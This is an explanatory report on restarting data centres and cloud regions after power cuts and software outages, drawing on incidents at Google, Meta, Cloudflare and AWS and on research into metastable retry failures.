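In these records, a node was five to ten times as likely to have a hardware failure in the month after a power problem as in a random month. After power outages, failures of circuit boards and power supplies rose the most, by 16 to 20 times, and memory failures rose fivefold. Processor failures did not clearly increase. Around a quarter of the nodes that had lost power needed unscheduled hardware maintenance within a month, nearly 90 times the usual rate. Software failures also rose sharply, mainly in shared storage.

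The Los Alamos machines are now more than 20 years old, and the records can't show that the outages caused all the later failures. Bad wiring could produce both an outage and a damaged power supply, and staff may have inspected machines more closely after a cut. But the pattern suggests that counting the machines that fail to start on the first day will miss many of the failures a power cut causes.

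### When the pumps stop but the servers keep running

A complete power cut stops both the servers and their cooling, so the servers produce no more heat. A partial failure can be more dangerous for the equipment because the cooling pumps may stop while the servers keep running.

Dense, liquid-cooled AI racks leave operators very little time to react when cooling fails. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 50 litres of water. Warming that much water by 1°C takes about 210 kilojoules, so if no heat leaves the loop, the water warms by 20°C in about 35 seconds. If the water stops moving, the small amount next to the chips heats up even faster. The chips should slow down and then switch themselves off before they are permanently damaged, but they would lose whatever they held in memory. An operator that wants an orderly shutdown therefore needs backup power for the pumps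 as well as the servers.

The Dutch hall warmed much more slowly, taking about two hours to reach 44°C. Its chillers never lost power, but their controller went offline during the voltage dip and failed to signal the pumps to restart. The chillers then shut down because no water was flowing. Staff eventually restarted the pumps by switching them to manual control, and they gave the controller a portable battery supply to prevent a repeat.

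Most of the equipment seems to have survived the heat. The four storage nodes that had overheated were working again after two and a quarter hours, shortly before the cooling fully recovered. Google's report lists no lost data and no servers damaged beyond repair. Shutting the machines down probably helped, although some had shut off before staff acted.

Recovery was still slow. Cooling returned just after 06:00 local time, and the services took about 3 to 11.6 hours more to recover. Little of that delay came from damage. The overheated storage for the bare-metal service was ready before the cooling had fully returned, but the first customer's server did not reboot until 2 hours and 18 minutes later. Some of the delay came from communication between companies. The building's operator took 19 minutes to tell Google that cooling was back and 41 minutes to confirm that power was, and engineers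 began restoring the private clouds' network ten minutes after that. The technician the network engineers needed on site arrived at 07:40, more than six hours after the original fault at 01:24.

Google gives two end times for the bare-metal service, 07:34 and 08:42 Pacific time. The earlier time also appears in the preliminary report of 17 July, so Google may have carried it into the final version without updating it. The later time is probably more accurate, since the detailed log shows the last reboot starting at 06:32, followed by time for checks.

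A shutdown in Frankfurt led to a similar wait. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024), an electrical arc in a power distribution unit cut some of the power and weakened the cooling, so engineers shut down equipment to protect it. They restored power at 21:44, began returning traffic at 00:30 and had every service back at 02:09, 4 hours and 25 minutes after power returned.

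The main recoveries in London, Frankfurt and the Dutch private clouds all took between about four and a half and five and a half hours, even though the machines had stopped in different ways. This suggests that an orderly shutdown can protect equipment and data without making the restart much faster, because engineers still have to restore and check each layer in turn. However, the similarity could be a coincidence, since the incidents differ in size and in the services affected.

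Cooling can also take a long time to restore. Some of Amazon's hardware in Virginia lost power when it overheated on 7 May 2026. CyberMaterial's *AWS EC2 Outage in US East 1* reports that temperatures that evening were still falling more slowly than the company had expected. An automatically generated summary in IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026) puts the time to restore the cooling and hardware at 26.5 hours, but such a summary is weak evidence for so exact a figure.

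### Which protection helps with which fault

No single device covers all these faults, and most of the protections have gaps:

| Fault | Main protection | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An SSD loses recent writes or part of its map | Capacitors in the drive | The drive's software may still make errors |
| Data disappears from a server's memory | Batteries in the rack and a warning to the software | Repeated cuts can drain the batteries |
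| An update stops halfway | A write log | The drive must keep log entries in order |
| A record is partly new and partly old | A checksum | It detects the damage, but repair needs another copy |
| Inrush current trips a breaker | Current limiters; starting racks in groups | The restart takes longer |
| A worn part does not start | Spare parts; planned restarts that expose weak parts early | Each restart adds some wear |
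| Pumps stop while servers run | Backup power for the pumps and their controllers; automatic shutdown | The machines still need a full restart |

Batteries help most if software uses the time they provide, and in London it does not seem to have done so. Capacitors inside a drive are more useful in a sudden cut because they work even if nobody notices the fault, but they protect only data that has already reached the drive.

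Backup equipment may also need to be checked before it can be used again. In another AWS outage, the backup units drained into the faulty grid and shut down so abruptly that technicians had to inspect them before reconnecting the power. AWS then had more than 80% of the affected virtual machines running within 74 minutes.

### A worked example with 100,000 accelerators

No operator appears to have published how many AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) fail after a power cut. The failure rates, repair times and workforce size in this example are assumptions. The site has 100,000 accelerators and 20 technicians, who each work eight hours a day.

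| | 0.1% do not restart | 1% do not restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failed accelerators | 100 | 1,000 |
| Technician-hours, at 1 hour per repair | 100 | 1,000 |
| Technician-hours, at 4 hours per repair | 400 | 4,000 |
| Working days for the whole team | 0.6 to 2.5 | 6 to 25 |

The team could finish within three days at the lower rate, but might need five working weeks and up to 1,000 spare parts at the higher one. Some repairs would be easier than this, because a second restart or a reconnected cable can be enough, while others would take longer. *A large scale study of failures*, which covers older supercomputers, found that the average repair took less than an hour on some systems and more than a day on others. These are elapsed times, which may differ from the labour involved.

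The share of computing capacity lost could be much larger than the share of accelerators that fail, because accelerators work in groups. If each accelerator fails independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 0.8% of eight-accelerator servers and 7% of 72-accelerator racks would have at least one failure. At 1%, those figures rise to about 7.7% and 52%, so if a single failure put a whole rack out of use, a site made up of these racks would lose about half its capacity.

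In practice, an operator can often run a rack with one accelerator missing, and failures may cluster in a few racks with bad power or cooling, leaving more of the others intact. Technicians can also first make the repairs that restore the most capacity. But the failure rate could also exceed 1%. Far more of the Los Alamos nodes needed hardware maintenance in the month after a power loss, and a new AI site could have its own weak points in liquid connectors, network cables or power supplies. An operator could improve on these guesses by recording how many accelerators fail on the first day after each planned shutdown and how many more fail over the next month.

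## Starting a whole region from cold: Meta's power-off tests

When one of Google's London zones lost power, the region's other two zones kept running. Some work could move to them, and much of the control plane survived. A power cut to a whole region removes that support, because every machine that could start, find or authorise another machine loses power at the same time. Meta has deliberately cut power to whole regions that were in use, and published an account of the tests in June 2026.

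### Cutting the power to live regions

Meta, then called Facebook, began rehearsing large shutdowns after Hurricane Sandy knocked out many data centres on the US East Coast in 2012. Its sites in North Carolina and Virginia survived the storm, but its engineers started to ask what would happen if they lost a whole data centre or region, according to Data Center Knowledge (2016). In these exercises, which the company calls storms, engineers take a service, a data centre or a region offline and check whether everything else keeps working.

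The newest kind of test, the Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm, cuts power without warning. Meta had already prepared for sudden power loss in a single fault domain, a group of machines that one fault could take down together. A region is typically 50 to 60 times as large. Cutting its power may take several copies of the same data offline together, and millions of services then have to start at once and find one another without outside help.

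Meta worked up to the full test in stages:

1. Engineers checked how services depended on one another while they were setting up new regions that had no users yet.
2. They ran tests in "shadow" regions, which replicate production regions.
3. They cut power to the newest production regions, which were also the smallest.
4. They cut power to large production regions that held critical storage, AI and data-analysis workloads.

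In the full test, engineers create a fault in the power supply that immediately cuts off the whole region, and they take no precautions beforehand. After a short delay, they "drain" the region by setting Meta's global schedulers and controllers to stop using it. Meta matched the delay to its usual response time in real incidents, so systems elsewhere may still send work to the region in the first minutes after it loses power.

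Meta kept to its rule that a power loss must not destroy data or do lasting harm. It accepted brief errors and some failed racks, and that systems elsewhere might have outdated routing information for a while or be slow to detect that the region was down. In general, it tolerated any problem that staff could fix within a reasonable time. It did not aim for stricter protection because it judged that this would take effort away from other work and might cause false alarms in normal operation.

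Meta describes the tests as successful, though not entirely smooth. It hasn't published the restoration times, the number of tests, the number of racks that failed or the cost.

The tests were easier than some real emergencies would be, because Meta's other regions kept running and the tests mostly covered storage and databases. Meta has yet to test regions that are serving live user traffic. Recovering from an order to halt all of a company's regions at once would be much harder, because no healthy region could take over the work or help with the restart. Still, Meta's willingness to cut power to regions with AI workloads suggests that it considers the cost of restarting one region acceptable when its staff have prepared.

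### The order of a cold start

Meta hasn't published its full start-up sequence, but its engineers have described which services depend on which others. The order below is a reconstruction from those descriptions and from the way data centres generally restart.

| Step | What starts | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power and cooling, a few circuits at a time | Every machine |
| 2 | Network equipment, including the separate network that staff use for repairs | All contact between machines |
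| 3 | The servers' own operating systems | Any program |
| 4 | Name lookup and security certificates | Programs that need to find and trust one another |
| 5 | The coordination store, a small and very reliable database | The services in steps 6 and 7 |
| 6 | The service directory, configuration and software packages | The scheduler and the programs it starts |
| 7 | The scheduler, which decides which machine runs which program | Nearly all other software |
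| 8 | Storage and databases, after any repairs | Applications |
| 9 | Applications, then users' traffic in steps | |

Steps 4 to 7 are hard to keep in order. A security service may itself run in a container (a packaged program that shares a machine with others), but at Meta every container needs a certificate before it can communicate. When Meta introduced its Belljar testing system, it noted that name lookup is normally so reliable that engineers forget it is a separate system on the network (Meta, 2022). Configuration causes similar trouble because it includes both the emergency switches and the settings of the system that distributes it.

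Some steps can overlap. For example, some engineers can begin to repair storage while others bring back the scheduler. But a single missing service at step 5 can stop every step below it in the table, even if all the hardware is working.

### When two services wait for each other

Suppose a scheduler keeps its list of machines and programs in a directory, which is itself a program that the scheduler has to start. This normally works because the directory runs as five copies. When one copy's machine fails, the scheduler reads from the other four and starts a replacement.

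After a power cut, all five copies of the directory are off. The scheduler starts and waits for the directory, but the directory can't start until the scheduler assigns it to a machine. Engineers call this a circular dependency, and more time or hardware won't resolve it. Someone has to start enough copies of the directory by hand for the scheduler to read it and take over.

Facebook deliberately created a similar loop. Twine, the system that schedules and runs the company's containers, relied on a coordination store called ZooKeeper. For years engineers ran ZooKeeper outside Twine to avoid a loop, but this setup lacked many of Twine's safety features, and ZooKeeper's copies often ended up in the same data centre. Facebook's *Containerizing ZooKeeper with Twine* reports that engineers typically took 12 hours to replace a failed machine by hand, while Twine found a replacement in under 90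 seconds. The company moved every ZooKeeper cluster onto Twine, including those Twine itself needed.

Engineers then built a way around each service that would be missing in a cold start:

| What is missing | How engineers start ZooKeeper without it |
|---|---|
| The scheduler | They take control of the program that manages containers on each machine and give it a saved description of what to run |
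| The configuration service | Each copy of ZooKeeper comes with its basic settings built in |
| The service directory | The most important clusters have permanent network addresses |
| The package service | They fetch the software directly from the simple storage system where it was first saved |

Only a few clusters need this treatment. For instance, once engineers have restored the clusters that support the package service, they can fetch everything else normally.

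#### Finding the loops in advance

Belljar tests whether a service can start when almost nothing else works. It sets up a group of virtual machines and blocks nearly all their network traffic, including traffic between programs on the same machine. This leaves little more than a working operating system, as a total outage would. The service's owners list the few outside systems it may use and supply the commands that staff would type to start it. Belljar runs the commands and reports a pass or a fail.

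Most fault tests switch off one chosen system and observe what breaks, so they find only the dependencies that someone thought to check. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 possible dependencies can fail in more than a million combinations. With Belljar, owners instead start with every system on an allowed list, then remove systems until only the necessary ones are left.

A pass means that the service can start when the systems on its list are working, but it doesn't show that those systems can start. One test can therefore miss a loop that runs through several services. Suppose the certificate service needs the scheduler, the scheduler needs the configuration service, and the configuration service needs certificates. Each team's list contains one entry that looks harmless, and the loop appears only when Meta joins the lists into a map, which it calls the recovery graph. This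 map differs from the one engineers get by tracing which services communicate in normal operation.

Meta runs the tests on new versions of its software before release, because small changes can create unintended dependencies. A Python upgrade made some recovery tools rely on obscure services. A permission check left emergency tools unable to work without Meta's web front end. In other cases, logging software could crash the tools that manage containers.

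#### Breaking a loop that got through

Meta's software changes too quickly for tests to catch everything, so Meta also built the Twine recovery kit, which can start Twine's own services when Twine is down. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an undated incident in which engineers needed tools of this kind.

By then Twine had two levels of scheduler. An ordinary scheduler ran the programs in each cluster, and a separate set of "meta" schedulers ran the ordinary schedulers and the stores that held their records. Someone had mistakenly put one of these stores under the control of an ordinary scheduler. Nothing went wrong until engineers released a version of the scheduler with a bug that made it stop the programs it was running. That stopped the store, and the scheduler failed without it. Engineers couldn't undo the release in the usual way because that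 also required the scheduler.

Engineers found the machines that had been running the scheduler. They put the right version of the program on one and started it by hand in a "recovery container", with the faulty code switched off. The scheduler took back control of the cluster and began restarting the programs it had stopped. Engineers could then withdraw the bad release normally and shut down the temporary container. They later moved the store to a higher-level scheduler to remove the loop.

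The bug reached only one data centre because Meta releases changes in stages. Engineers moved users' traffic elsewhere, so most users noticed only a short interruption. But Meta's checks had missed the loop, and the incident could have been far worse if the same release had gone everywhere. Lopreiato and colleagues also point out that engineers rarely use recovery tools in real emergencies and may be slow or make mistakes under stress. Their team now holds regular, mandatory drills.

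#### A shutdown signal that disabled its sender

The power-off tests revealed another kind of loop. When part of a region is about to go offline or already has, Twine sends its services a message called an unavailability event to coordinate how they shut down and recover. In a region-wide event, the control plane services sending the message also received it and shut down in response. Some other services then never received the message, and nothing was left running that could clean them up.

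Meta calls this the boomerang problem. Engineers decided to let control plane services ignore power-related shutdown messages, which avoided having to maintain a list of services that should not receive them. Anyone designing an emergency stop faces the same difficulty, because the system that carries out the stop has to keep working until the stop is complete.

### Facebook's return in October 2021

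Meta had to bring everything back at once before these tests, though not after a power cut. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, an engineer's command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The servers used to look up Facebook's internet addresses could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses from the internet, as they were designed to do. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

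Many of the tools engineers needed for the repair relied on the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres. Strong physical security slowed them down, and the routers were deliberately hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook (2021) still considered the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

The machines had kept their power throughout, so the event was closer to a software halt than to a power cut. But with no users to serve, electricity use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Engineers feared that a sudden return of traffic would cause new crashes and that the jump in demand could endanger "everything from electrical systems to caches".

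A cache keeps copies of popular data so that the main databases don't have to answer every request. A small drop in the share of requests it answers can greatly increase the load on the databases. If a cache normally answers 99% of requests, the databases handle the other 1%. If many of the copies are missing or out of date and the cache answers only 90%, the databases have ten times as much work, just as users are all trying to reconnect.

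Engineers had practiced raising the load gradually in storm drills, and the services came back without another large failure. This is good evidence that the drills were useful, although it comes from the company that ran them. Facebook had never rehearsed losing its whole internal network, so the drills helped more with restoring traffic than with the hours before that. The company has not published how long the gradual return took, only that services came back "relatively quickly".

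### What the grid can take back

A jump of tens of megawatts is mainly a problem for the site and its local connection. When many data centres leave the grid or return together, the whole regional grid has to adjust, because power stations must match demand from moment to moment. If a large amount of demand disappears, generators speed up and voltage rises, and the opposite happens if it all comes back suddenly.

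On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid without warning. In *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, traced the event to a failed lightning arrester on a power line. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

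The data centres switched to their backup supplies, as their owners had intended. Some types of UPS return to the grid automatically once the voltage is normal, but staff usually have to switch back those that use a flywheel and a diesel engine. Many sites also had a control that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that point, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours.

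The return caused no significant problems in 2024. But NERC warned that an uncontrolled return could cause problems in future, and recommended that grid operators' agreements with large users set a ramp rate, a limit on how fast those users may add demand.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a fault on another Virginia line, data centres cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts, and the resulting rise in voltage caused a further loss of 1,099 megawatts. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its demand. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. The grid can therefore withstand a sudden loss of demand this large, at least under the conditions of that morning.

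Reconnecting a data centre quickly may be more dangerous than reconnecting it slowly, even after a small loss of load. All the generators on a grid have to turn in step. In a simulation in NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), several generators fall out of step after a data centre disconnects from the grid and quickly reconnects. The danger is greatest where a power station and a data centre are both at the end of a weak connection, because the station has nowhere else to send its power when the data centre stops.

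In May 2026 NERC asked grid planners to collect the voltage at which each large computing site would reconnect, how long it would wait before reconnecting, and how fast its demand could rise and fall. It also asked grid operators to agree on emergency procedures with the sites. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) required companies to report on their progress but not to take these steps.

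A week before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. The proposals passed their final industry ballot by mid-October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected through short voltage dips until 2027.

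POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary written in a personal capacity by an AWS electrical engineer, argues that data centres should give the grid "a restore sequence, not just a trip setting." With an agreed sequence, power stations could prepare for the returning demand.

None of these documents gives a typical ramp rate, so this example assumes 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would need 25 minutes to return to full demand. Software and storage usually take hours to restore, and much of the ramp could overlap with that work. If all the sites behind the 3,800-megawatt loss had to share the same limit, they would need 3 hours and 10 minutes, so the grid is more likely to delay a restart when many sites stop together.

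Turning the machines on brings back only part of the demand for power, because an idle server draws much less than a busy one. The rest returns when the work starts, and a large AI training run can start on thousands of chips at once. To control how fast demand rises, the operator may have to start such jobs in stages, as well as the machines.

### Two power losses at one Portland site

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, twice lost power at the same data centre near Portland, Oregon, in less than five months. Between the two failures, it rebuilt many of its systems to survive the loss of that building.

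Cloudflare ran its control plane mainly from three data centres in the same area. Another company, Flexential, owned the largest. On 2 November 2023 an electrical fault there shut down the grid supply and the generators. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but began to fail after four. According to Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that the door system had no battery backup and that the only technician on site had been in the job for a week.

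Flexential restarted the generators about an hour after the failure and began restoring power circuit by circuit. It then found that Cloudflare's circuit breakers were faulty and that it did not have enough replacements on site. Cloudflare moved the services it needed most to backup sites in Europe, where repeated requests overloaded them until engineers limited the traffic. Most of the control plane was stable 6 hours and 13 minutes after the first failure.

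The other two Portland data centres should have kept the critical services running, but some of those services depended on programs that ran only in the failed building. Cloudflare had tested switching off each of the other two sites, both of them together, and the part of the Flexential site that held the critical services. It had never switched off the whole Flexential site, so the tests missed these dependencies. Meta's full power-off tests are designed to expose dependencies like these.

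Reliable power returned to the building at 22:48 UTC, about 11 hours after the failure. Prince sent most of the exhausted staff to rest and put off the cold start until morning to reduce the risk of mistakes. The machines had probably lost and regained power several times, and nobody could be sure what state they were in, so engineers decided to rebuild everything. They started the network equipment first and then spent three hours rebuilding the servers that hold the configuration for all the others. Each remaining server took between 10 minutes and 2 hours. Engineers rebuilt many at once, but some had to wait for others.

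On 26 March 2024 the building's switchboards failed and Cloudflare lost all power there again. This time its control plane automatically moved to the other two Portland sites, as Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman reported in *Major data center power failure (again)*.

| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most customers could change their settings again | After 6 h 13 min | After 7 min |
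| Delivery of traffic logs to customers | Stopped for most of the outage, with some logs lost | Continued |
| Analytics, which show customers their traffic | Fully back after 40 h 41 min | Back later the same day |
| Cold start of the building | About 72 h by the later account | About 10 h |

The 72-hour figure doesn't match Cloudflare's first account, in which every service was back 29 hours and 37 minutes after reliable power returned, including the overnight rest. The longer figure may include work on the building after customers' services had recovered. The second cold start was about seven times as fast as the first by the 72-hour figure, or about three times as fast by the shorter one.

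Preparation probably explains only part of that gain. In March 2024 the main repair was to correct the settings on the switchboards, and Cloudflare doesn't mention repeated power cycles or a search for spare parts. Preparation contributed much more to the seven-minute recovery, which didn't depend on the building because more than 100 databases switched to other sites without human help.

To achieve this, Cloudflare redirected all non-critical engineering work to reliability for five months and added a large amount of server and network capacity. It also cut off the site in a February 2024 test, which exposed a flaw in the log system in time to fix it. Analytics still could not recover until the building had power again. Cloudflare had started adding capacity for analytics elsewhere right after the first outage, but the system was so large that it hadn't finished when the power failed again.

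## Restarting machines that never lost power: Amazon's Virginia outage, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, AWS's northern Virginia region took almost 12 hours to return to normal after engineers had repaired the original fault. The fault had not cut power to any server, and AWS mentions no damaged hardware. AWS has published detailed times for the outage, but Facebook never published how long its services took to return after a comparable failure in 2021, when its machines stayed on but could not reach one another.

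The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which gives them the network addresses to connect to. Two copies of the software that updates these addresses were running at the same time, one of them unusually slowly. The slow copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB's address record empty at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October. The automatic system could not repair the record. Engineers had restored it by 02:25 the next morning, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

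### After the repair

| Pacific time | Event | Time since the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty | |
| 02:25 | Engineers have restored the record | 0 |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming requests and start restarting the software that manages physical servers | 1 h 49 min |
| 05:28 | All physical servers are under management again; some launches of virtual machines succeed | 3 h 3 min |
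| 06:21 | A backlog starts to delay new machines' network settings | 3 h 56 min |
| 10:36 | Network settings arrive at normal speed | 8 h 11 min |
| 11:23 | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests | 8 h 58 min |
| 13:50 | Launches are back to normal | 11 h 25 min |
| 14:20 | Container services recover; AWS counts the outage as over | 11 h 55 min |
| 04:05 on 21 October | The last data-warehouse clusters recover | 25 h 40 min |

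By AWS's count, the outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. Restoration took 82% of that time, a slightly larger share than in London. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Customers who needed new ones, or whose services depended on AWS launching them, had the most trouble.

#### Leases that expired before AWS could renew them

AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control. To keep the lease, the software must complete a check on the server every few minutes, and that check uses DynamoDB. When DynamoDB became unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. The servers kept running their existing virtual machines, but AWS could not place new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who requested new virtual machines received an "insufficient capacity" error even though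 the hardware was working.

Once DynamoDB was back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. Attempts timed out before they could finish because there were so many servers, and the software added new attempts to the queue. AWS describes this as congestive collapse. Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several fixes, taking care not to cause further problems. At 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management software, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease 74 minutes later.

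The software had therefore made no progress for up to 109 minutes on a job that took 74 minutes once engineers had cleared the queues. A tested procedure might have saved much of that time.

The length of the original fault probably mattered too, because leases ran out gradually over more than two and a half hours. A repair within the first few minutes would have left far fewer to renew, perhaps few enough to avoid the collapse. In London, though, a shorter power cut would have made little difference to the storage repairs. A software halt that blocks a shared service may be easy to reverse at first and become harder as leases, passwords and other temporary records expire.

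#### A backlog of network settings

A new virtual machine can't communicate until a separate system, Network Manager, has distributed its network settings. Changes to these settings had piled up while the leases were missing, including those for machines that customers had shut down during the outage. Network Manager began processing the backlog at 05:28, but by 06:21 it was distributing settings with delays. For the next few hours, customers could start a machine that nothing could connect to. Engineers reduced the load, and delays were back to normal at 10:36.

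This was the longest step, at 5 hours and 8 minutes. Network Manager seems to have spent most of that time slowly completing a large backlog of useful work, since AWS doesn't describe it as stuck in the way the lease software was. Each system could start once the one before it had recovered, so there was no circular dependency of the kind Meta found.

The missing settings also disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines and stop sending it to any that fail regular tests. They were testing new machines whose settings had not fully arrived. Healthy machines failed one test and passed the next, so the load balancers repeatedly removed and restored them. The changing results put more load on the testing system, which slowed down and caused some load balancers to take a whole zone's capacity out of use. Engineers turned off these automatic removals at 09:36, which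 ended the connection errors.

Automatic replacement also caused trouble. The failed tests led AWS to shut down some of the machines behind Lambda, its service for running short programs, while it could not easily launch others. In Redshift, a data-warehouse service, temporary credentials expired on some clusters, and the software tried to replace the machines they ran on. The replacements could not start, so the clusters stayed unavailable. Redshift began launching replacements at 14:46, after the main outage was over, and staff restored the last clusters at 04:05 the next morning.

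#### Lifting the limits

Network settings were arriving normally by 10:36, but launches took another 3 hours and 14 minutes to return fully to normal. Engineers waited 47 minutes for requests to settle, then took almost two and a half hours to remove the limits. These cautious steps took up 28% of the time between the repair and the return of normal launches. AWS hasn't estimated how much faster it could safely have gone.

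### Why a queue can stay stuck

Engineers call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. A brief problem pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the problem has ended. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues coined the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems. They found that such failures can happen without broken hardware, configuration errors or software bugs, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system faster or more reliable. Restart overload is the form that matters most after a shutdown.

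Retrying, or sending a request again, helps when a single request gets lost but does harm when requests are late because the server is overloaded. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small case in which new requests arrive at an average of 9.5 a second and the server can handle 10. A client that has waited 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times, while the old copy stays in the queue.

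A request with 90 others ahead of it waits about 9 seconds, so the system behaves quite differently on either side of that length:

| | Queue well below 90 | Queue well above 90 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per second | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Attempts per request | 1 | Up to 4 |
| Attempts arriving per second | 9.5 | Up to 38 |
| Attempts the server can handle per second | 10 | 10 |
| Requests answered in time | Nearly all | Almost none |

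In the simulation, new requests rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue filled during the surge and was still full 600 seconds after it ended. A queue of 100 would have drained in about 200 seconds without retries, because the server can handle 0.5 more requests a second than arrive. With retries, the server was as busy as before but spent nearly all its time on requests that clients had given up on. By the time it answered one of these, another copy was already in the queue.

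Operators can clear the queue by shedding load, which means refusing some requests. When every request produces four attempts, new requests have to fall below 2.5 a second before the server can catch up, because it can handle only 10 attempts a second. Alvaro and colleagues found that a much milder cut, to 8 a second, cleared their queue quickly. That queue held only about 100 requests, just past the tipping point, so some clients were probably still getting answers in time. Once the queue is short enough for the retries to stop, it shrinks by two requests a second.

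Operators can also empty the queue, which discards the old copies all at once. AWS used both methods when it limited incoming work and restarted its lease software.

Plenty of spare capacity doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received only 5. Clients waited 5 seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a server whose queue could hold 150 requests stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the test, while one whose queue could hold only 35 recovered.

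The reason is that a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as clients will wait. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the server answers every request it accepts in time and rejects the rest immediately. The longer queue rejects fewer requests, but during a surge it mostly holds ones whose clients will have given up by the time the server reaches them.

### How often this happens

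*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from a search of hundreds of public incident reports, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers ended more than 55% of them by reducing load directly. The most common duration was between 4 and 10 hours, and the longest failure lasted more than three days. The reports often left out details, so the researchers marked some cases as only plausible.

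One of the failures, in AWS's SimpleDB database in June 2014, followed a power loss. Huang and colleagues identify retries as the reason the database stayed down. Engineers had to shed load and restart servers. SimpleDB was almost entirely unavailable for two hours, and customers then had trouble creating and deleting data collections for another 2 hours and 14 minutes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon SimpleDB Service Disruption*. A power cut can therefore lead to restart overload on top of the storage repairs and equipment checks it already requires.

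Huang and colleagues also explain that companies accept the risk because running a system close to its limits is cheaper than keeping enough capacity for every surge, and it works well until something disturbs the system. Operators usually have to guess how close they can safely get, because a load test on a real service can take a day or more to set up and run, which is too long to try every combination of queue length, timeout and retries. Alvaro and colleagues built a mathematical model that can estimate in milliseconds which combinations are dangerous, although they still check its predictions with simulations and real tests.

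### Google's restart in June 2025

Google had a shorter outage four months before Amazon's. On 12 June 2025, a policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within quota. As in Virginia, the outage did not affect virtual machines that were already running.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40, according to Google's full report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Smaller regions started to recover first. In us-central1, a larger region, copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the regional database they were all trying to read. Google admitted that the software did not wait a random interval before retrying. Engineers limited how fast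 new copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

The incident began at 10:49 Pacific time (Google, 2025). All regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48, and us-central1 recovered at 13:49. The overload therefore kept that region down for about an hour longer than the rest, and some products needed up to another hour or more to clear their backlogs. Removing the faulty check took only 40 minutes, but even the regions without the overload needed well over an hour after that to recover fully.

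### Preventing restart overload

Google promised to check that all its systems use randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program roughly doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt and adds a random amount, so that programs that failed at the same time don't all retry at once.

Suppose 10,000 programs restart at once, and each needs one answer from a database that can handle 100 requests a second. A program that gets no answer within 10 seconds sends its request again. If all the programs send their requests immediately, the database answers 1,000 in the first 10 seconds, and the other 9,000 programs send a second request while their first is still in the queue. If each program instead sends its request at a random moment in the first 200 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second and the database can keep up. The restart then takes a little over three minutes.

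Random delays protect a system only if the programs calling it use them, and a cloud provider doesn't control all its customers' software. Providers therefore also limit the load they accept. AWS plans to make the system that distributes network settings accept less new work as its queue grows. It will also limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when tests fail. During a recovery, operators raise the limits in steps, as AWS did from 11:23 and Google did in London. All these limits temporarily turn away or delay real customers.

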